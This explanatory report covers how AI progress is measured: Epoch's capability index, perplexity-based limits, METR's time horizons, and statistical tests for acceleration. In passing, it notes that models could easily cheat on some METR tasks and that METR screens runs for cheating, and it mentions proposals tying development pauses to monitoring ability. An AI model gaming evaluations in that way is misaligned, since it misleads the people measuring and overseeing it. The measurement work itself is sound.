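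In Epoch AI's table of scores, Claude Fable 5 has the highest ECI of any model released through July 2026, at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.5 points of it, with intervals about six points wide, so it is unclear which of the four was best. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later, so the frontier is probably higher now. With the slopes above, a model at 162.5 should score about 97% on ARC-AGI and 80% on WeirdML.

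### How well the index fits, and why old scores change

One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.81) on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of the predictions, because the predictions were fitted to the same scores.

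The errors differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. Anthropic has probably focused more on code and Google more on images, and a single number cannot show that difference. For the same reason, a model that is excellent in one narrow field may have a low ECI.

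Old scores change because Epoch AI estimates all the models' scores and the tests' difficulties together. In the made-up example, suppose a new model D scores 95% on the easy test and 73% on the hard one. That puts D three units above the easy test and one above the hard test, so the hard test seems only two units harder, whereas B's results implied three. A fit that gives both models equal weight would put the difference at 2.5. C's lead over A would fall from 4 units to 3.5, even though nobody had retested either model.

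New results for either anchor model can also shift the rest of the scale, because the anchors stay at 130 and 150 by definition. Gemini 3 Pro's ECI was 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and is 153.06 in the current table. This 0.9-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty but larger than Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, so ECI scores are best compared within the same version.

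The newest models' scores are the most likely to change. When a benchmark is so hard that every model scores close to zero, the fit tends to overestimate its difficulty, as the original paper acknowledges. A model that does well on such a benchmark may be rated too highly at first, then drop once other models catch up. Claims that progress has just sped up or slowed down depend most on these scores.

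### Why capability has no natural unit

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10°C to 20°C is as large a change as going from 20°C to 30°C. Any claim that progress has slowed compares the size of two improvements, so it needs an interval scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is one. Test results are good evidence of which of two models is better, but much weaker evidence of how much better.

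Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 30 and 60 on some scale. The gains are 20 and then 30, so progress is speeding up on this scale. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count as equal steps, progress is slowing down, because the first gain is a tripling and the second only a doubling. Both scales rank the models in the same order, so the ranking alone can't show which scale is right.

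Not every set of numbers is so sensitive:

| Three successive models | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 60 | +10, then +40: speeding up | ×2, then ×3: speeding up |
| 10, 30, 60 | +20, then +30: speeding up | ×3, then ×2: slowing down |
| 10, 40, 60 | +30, then +20: slowing down | ×4, then ×1.5: slowing down |

When positive numbers are rising, as here, acceleration on the logarithmic scale implies acceleration on the ordinary one, and a slowdown on the ordinary scale implies a slowdown on the logarithmic one. A claim is therefore more convincing if it holds on the stricter scale, which is the logarithmic one for acceleration and the ordinary one for a slowdown. Even then it isn't certain, because a strange enough scale could reverse any of these results.

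Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that this is true only by assumption, because the formula gives every benchmark's curve the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Going from 12% to 27% then always takes the same improvement as going from 88% to 95%, whether the benchmark is a law exam or a set of coding problems. If the curves could have different shapes, the same scores would fit many different distances between the models.

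This choice of curve probably matters little for the overall picture. Lewis calculates that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks would look much the same. But ranks are a poor measure of progress. If a company released 100 small upgrades instead of one large one, the top rank would climb 100 places instead of one, even if the final model were equally capable. A smooth trend on a chart is therefore weak evidence that the distances between scores are right.

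The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Benchmark developers aim for tests that separate current models. Since 2024, many new benchmarks have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. Some of the ECI's apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from a change in what the index measures.

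Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. WeirdML has a shallow slope and showed no acceleration, which fits the theory. But the same result would appear if models really had started to improve faster at mathematics and ordinary coding but not at WeirdML's odd problems. Adding more benchmarks may not help much, because they tend to resemble each other. Lizka suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend could amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

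### What can justify a scale

One reason to prefer a scale is that it predicts other measurements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether capability scores predict METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, fitted to about 60% of the models and checked on the others, had an *R*² of 0.85. The *R*² for GPQA Diamond scores was 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had an *R*² of 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high *R*² is easy to get with so few.

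This is decent evidence that the ECI captures something broader than its own tests, but weaker evidence of how far apart models are. METR's method uses a very similar formula, and Lewis suspects that its task set has the same flaw as the ECI, in that easier tasks separate models less sharply than harder ones. If so, the two scales would agree partly because they are distorted in the same way.

Another defence is that some measures use units that people understand outside the test, such as hours and dollars. Lizka trusts time horizons, the profits an AI agent earns, and the time people save with AI help more than the share of a mixed set of tasks that an AI completes. Lewis answers that a real unit can still measure the wrong thing. The number of words a person knows is a real count, but going from 2,000 to 3,000 is a much bigger step in learning a language than going from 30,000 to 31,000.

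Some useful comparisons don't depend on a scale's units. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had an ECI of 157.3 when it came out in July 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to exceed that score, in March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change this lag, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Given Kimi K3's interval of 154.7 to 159.7, a lag of three to seven months is plausible. But a lag only compares developers, so it cannot show whether the frontier is speeding up.

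### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring AI progress by how well models predict text they have not seen, which requires no exam questions. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage and that later methods mainly harness it. If so, measuring how well models predict unseen text would be the best way to follow AI progress.

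For a text of *N* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*,

and perplexity is e^loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The measure needs no graders, and models are unlikely to reach its limit soon, although no model can predict text perfectly.

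OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

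Pachocki also wants companies to use the measure to control the pace of development. They would agree on limits and not cross the first one until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), an article in The Rupture Brief. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for such limits on November 30.

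On this scale, the progress of OpenAI's models sped up about sevenfold in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the ECI frontier as having advanced linearly since September 2024. Progress in 2026 can therefore look like a sharp acceleration or a continuation of the earlier trend, depending on which finding is quoted. The two are compatible because the loss covers only one company's models before their later training, whereas the ECI covers finished models from every company.

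Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. Epoch AI's scores for the same models are in the last column.

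| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is about 15 points ahead on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is still well behind o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's scores are within about two points of Anthropic's, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's choice of index. OpenAI's best ECI rose from 126 to 147 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, but loss alone would show almost no progress over that period.

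Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss. The study used perplexity and release date to predict the ECI of 19 reasoning models with freely downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, ECI still rose 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the pace of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Measuring perplexity on web text instead of code made little difference. If the same held at the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that this is far from certain, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into other methods.

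The second drawback Kaplan names is that developers can change the loss through how they set up the training or format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same thing as a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves comparable.

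The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

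## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability in hours of human work. It is the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. Unlike a percentage, the scale has no maximum, because someone can always set a longer task. But METR has had to keep adding longer tasks as models have improved, and changing the tasks can change the measured trend.

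### From human times to a horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which for *n* times is the *n*th root of their product. If one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurements for 29% of its 228 tasks and used a value from an expert instead.

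The model then attempts each task six to eight times, with tools and a limit on how much text it can generate. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *β* determines how sharply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. It gives each task in a family of *n* similar tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so 16 variants of one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks.

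The length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time comes from the same curve. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives ln 4 = *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*), and therefore

80% horizon = *h* / 4^(1/*β*).

GPT-5 makes a good example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original estimates as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the two is about 5.5, so *β* must be about 0.81. That is enough to calculate the rest of the curve:

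| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report horizons at that level, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could change the result. The 80% horizon also needs some caution, because the curve has only two parameters and the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails, because its fitted curve has become shallower.

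### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

A model with a two-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so someone can't trust it with a two-hour job. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help with the mixed group but not with the tasks it always fails.

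The human times also come from people who are new to the problem. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, so an employee who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with complete instructions and a program that can grade the result. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Horizons on company work are far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts METR-based 80% horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

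A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The 2025 trend and the January 2026 revision

METR published its first set of horizons (TH1) in March 2025. It plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line, with an *R*² of 0.98. A straight line on such a plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. A doubling time of *T* months multiplies the horizon each year by

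2^(12/*T*),

which is about 3.3 when *T* is 7.

METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (TH1.1), added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. METR removed or changed tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or models could easily cheat on them.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
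| Doubling time, models since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused the oldest models' TH1 results instead of retesting them. It is 196 days, which is closer to six and a half months than seven and means growth by a factor of 3.6 per year. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by about a fifth.

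METR's estimates for the same models changed when it switched to the new tasks. On the old tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, 26 times as long. On the new tasks, the estimates were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a ratio of 61. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so the estimates for these two models alone imply a doubling every 6.2 months on the old tasks and every 4.9 months on the new ones. METR had also switched testing software, but that explained only a small part of the difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

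The revision made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, fell from about 21 hours to 12. The improvement didn't last long, because models soon became too capable for the new tasks as well.

### The ceiling in spring 2026

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. TH1.1 had few tasks longer than the estimate and none longer than 30 hours, so there was little evidence of where Opus 4.6 would start to fail. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

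When long tasks are scarce, a model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on its results on short, easy tasks, which should hardly matter. In a March 2026 analysis, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

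A few tasks could have a similar effect. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

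### Longer tasks and judgment in the November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR introduced a new version of its task set (TH2), which Kinniment and colleagues describe in an update on public models. To measure longer horizons, it includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

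At a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows about 10-fold in one year and 100-fold in two, compared with 11-fold in two years at the seven-month pace. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, had already put the recent pace at tenfold a year, but predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computation. The November figure showed no sign of this slowdown.

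The doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months are not enough on their own to show that progress became twice as fast. The seven-month figure covers models from 2019 to early 2025 on the original tasks. On the TH1.1 tasks, the doubling time was already about 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, so 3.6 months falls between two earlier estimates. News reports on the update added to the confusion by giving the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. Showing that the pace changed would require testing for a break in the trend within one consistent series.

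The update also covers designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, work that a program can't grade. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and people scored the arguments better than the models did. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to this kind of work because success is hard to define or, as with choosing a research direction, may take months to confirm.

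Models are nevertheless improving at work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are too few judgment tasks to estimate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore describes progress only on tasks with checkable results.

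### How much the horizons depend on the curve

The logistic curve is a convenient choice, and other curves fit about as well. METR tried several on the TH1.1 data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One of the simplest changes, giving every model the same slope, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

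Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

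Frontier models passed through this flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, with a horizon of about an hour. Horizons grew rapidly in those two years, but some of the doublings may have required less improvement than doublings at other task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that every doubling represents the same amount of improvement, though not that horizons have grown exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem with its units.

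### How much they depend on the human times

METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates it uses for some tasks fall within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* shows how wrong the listed lengths can be, since METR's data put the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

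Such errors tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose 20 tasks each take eight hours, but the estimates are off by up to a factor of four in either direction. A few of the tasks will be recorded as taking 20 or 30 hours, and these will be among the longest in the set. A model that completes them will seem able to do 30-hour work. METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

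By contrast, leaving out failed human attempts makes time horizons shorter. METR averages only the successful times, so if three people give up after ten hours and a fourth finishes in five, the task is counted as five hours long. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

This reanalysis, from late November 2026, also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. ErnestScribbler tested an error that shifts all the human times in the same direction by as much as two people's times typically differ. Such an error would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

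### Why the trend is firmer than its points

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If three successive models have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, and all the human times are too short by a factor of 2.3, the corrected horizons are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double from each model to the next. On a logarithmic plot, the correction moves the line up without changing its slope.

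Errors that differ between models matter more, but they affect the doubling time much less than they affect the horizon itself. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. Replacing the 12 hours with the ends of its interval, 5.3 and 66 hours, gives doubling times of 5.4 and 3.5 months. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, but the doubling times differ by a factor of less than 1.6. A line fitted to many models depends even less on any one of them.

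Adjusting for failed human attempts also has little effect on the slope. Even if the adjustment raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the ratio between them would grow by only about 15%, or a fifth of a doubling over the whole series.

The trend would be wrong if the errors grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests one way this could happen, which is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Suppose ordinary experts timed the one-hour tasks, but people who work twice as fast timed the eight-hour ones. A model whose measured horizon rose from 1 to 8 hours in a year would really have gone from 1 to 16 hours of ordinary expert time. That is four doublings instead of three, so the doubling time would be three months, not four, and METR would be understating the pace of progress. Outsiders can't test for this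 bias with the available data, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Overestimating how long the longest tasks take people would instead make progress look faster than it is, since only the newest models' horizons depend on those tasks. This is a particular concern for the November update, because most of its human times are estimates. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks are too high by a larger factor than its times for one-hour tasks, the true doubling time is longer than 3.6 months.

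The choice of tasks can also change the measured trend. Replacing TH1 with TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, a larger change than any in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which varied only the treatment of the human times. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, although the horizons differ a great deal. In a reply published by Transformer, a critic objects that those comparisons share METR's weaknesses: many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models for all of these benchmarks. If companies have been doing more of that training each year, horizons will have risen faster than models' ability to do unfamiliar work of the same length.

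Even an accurate trend is weak evidence about future progress. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the TH1.1 results. All four fit the existing data about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

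## Estimating the rate of progress and testing whether it changed

When several curves fit past scores equally well, a good fit alone cannot show whether progress is speeding up. A better test is to fit each curve to only the earlier scores and see how well it predicts the later ones. A researcher first has to decide which models to include and what date to give each one, and both decisions can change the result.

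### Which models and which dates

Most studies of the frontier use record-setting models, meaning those that scored higher on release than every earlier model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI counts 13 such reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026. A rate calculated from just two of them depends heavily on which two. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 147.1 in April 2025, and the pace leading up to it varies with the starting point:

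| Starting model | Release date | ECI | Average pace from there to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 136.6 | 17.6 points a year |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 13.4 points a year |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | 144.6 | 55 points a year |

o1-mini was a small model, and the full o1 followed three months later with a score six points higher. Starting from o1-mini includes that jump, and starting from o1 leaves it out. Someone who wanted to show that progress slowed in early 2025 could compare the pace between o1-mini and o1, 23 points a year, with the 13.4 that followed. The scores are uncertain too. If the true scores of o1 and o3 were at opposite ends of their 90% intervals, the pace between them could be as low as 5 points a year or as high as 23.

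Analyses usually plot scores by release date because release dates are public, but a company may finish a model months before releasing it. If scores rise 14 points a year, a company that starts holding its models back three months longer will fall 3.5 points below its old trend, even if its research has not slowed.

Wrong dates can also distort the estimated pace. An earlier Epoch AI dataset lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. The later dataset lists two versions of the model, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with a score of 132.7, so the earlier dataset seems to have paired the September score with the May date. Moving that score to September lowers the average pace since GPT-4 from 5.4 points a year to 4.3.

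### Fitting a line and looking for a break

A straight line uses every record instead of just two. If *t* is the time in years and *y* is the score, the method of least squares finds the values of *a* and *b* in

*y* = *a* + *bt*

that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The slope *b* is the pace, and its standard error is

SE = *s* / √(Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²),

where *s* is the typical distance between the scores and the line, and *t̄* is the average date. A longer period makes the sum larger and the estimate more precise.

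The 13 reasoning records typically fall about 1.2 points from their line, which rises 14.2 points a year with a standard error of about 0.6. Four records spread evenly over half a year, with the same scatter, would give a standard error of about 3, too large to tell a pace of 14 points a year from a pace of 10. These standard errors account only for scatter around the line, not for any faults in the scale.

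To test for a change of pace, a researcher can let the line bend once, at a date *τ*:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*).

The pace is *b* before the break and *b* + *c* after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for a break in the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit had a break on April 8, 2024, with a pace of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

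A line with a break always fits at least as well as one without, because it has two more values to adjust. Two standard measures correct for this, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*
BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable values, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. Adding the break lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The AIC difference of 5.2 gives odds of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5 to 1, in favour of the break. Under the stricter BIC, the odds are 5.7 to 1. Both odds are probably somewhat too high, because the criteria count the break date as one ordinary value even though the search could choose whichever of thousands of dates happened to fit best.

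Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. The speedup had a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date of the break ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. That whole range is before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation. But the early date for Gemini 1.5 Pro would make the break seem earlier than it was. On METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a break in October 2024 and a speedup of 40%.

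This analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one. It did not test for smooth acceleration, which can look much like a single break when there are only 17 records.

### Epoch AI's study of four measures

Epoch AI compared a wider range of curves in its April 2026 study of the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML V2. For each measure, the study fitted eight curves:

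| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a break | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented linear | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
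| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | Rises, depending on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

Epoch AI constrained the last five curves to describe steady or accelerating progress. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could describe a slowdown, so the study was better suited to finding acceleration than a slowdown.

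The test of each curve worked like a series of forecasts. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and predicted those of the next six months. It then added one more observation, fitted the curve again and made new predictions, and so on to the end of the data. The curve with the smallest root mean square error won:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted score − actual score)²).

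A curve that is too flexible may fit the early data closely but will usually do badly on this test. Epoch AI chose the six-month horizon in advance and also tried shorter and longer ones. To see whether the result depended on a single model, it left out parts of the data in turn and checked whether a different curve did best.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because companies that release more models can seem to be progressing faster. One version used every record-setting model, and another used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score day by day, one as a series of steps and the other with straight lines between records. The general conclusions were the same in all four.

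The reasoning split predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on each individual measure, several accelerating curves also predicted well, and those curves soon diverge when extended into the future. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but not of how. The reasoning split also had an advantage that this kind of test cannot remove, because Epoch AI chose it in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had been important.

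WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on coding with few attempts and no outside tools. If so, progress elsewhere sped up partly because models improved at particular kinds of work. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real acceleration. Its result is therefore weaker evidence for a steady pace than the other three results are for acceleration.

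All three measures that accelerated consist mostly of coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. There are signs of fast progress elsewhere. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models won more than nine in ten games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its base difficulty, and that six months earlier the best models had struggled to win at all. But six months is a short period, there is no earlier rate to compare it with, and a computer can also check who won a game.

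### Why Epoch AI's two ECI estimates differ

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15. In a later analysis, using data from September 2026, it estimated 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The estimates of 8 and 6 differ mainly because the two analyses start at different dates.

The first analysis begins in December 2021, when Google's GLaM scored 109.0. The frontier then rose by about 13 points a year until March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 125.8. The later analysis begins with GPT-4. The next record came almost 12 months later, when Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher.

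The two analyses also treat the arrival of reasoning models differently. The first uses a continuous line, so any sudden gain has to appear as a steeper slope. The later one uses separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, 4.7 points above the other, and that jump doesn't count towards the pace of 14 points a year.

How much progress appears to have accelerated depends on the starting date. If GLaM's score is right, the frontier moved nearly as fast in 2022 as in 2025, and the slow year after GPT-4 was the exception. But few benchmark results exist for such old models, and GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116, so the data support a comparison with 2023 much better than one with 2022.

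The frontier has clearly outpaced the older non-reasoning trend. If that trend had continued, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

The reasoning line predicted a frontier score of about 168 for the second week of November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, have since reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is the upper limit of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. A new model's first estimated score often falls as more results come in, so this score is a reason to suspect another acceleration but does not establish one.

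### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Fable 5.2, let METR study how fast its models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

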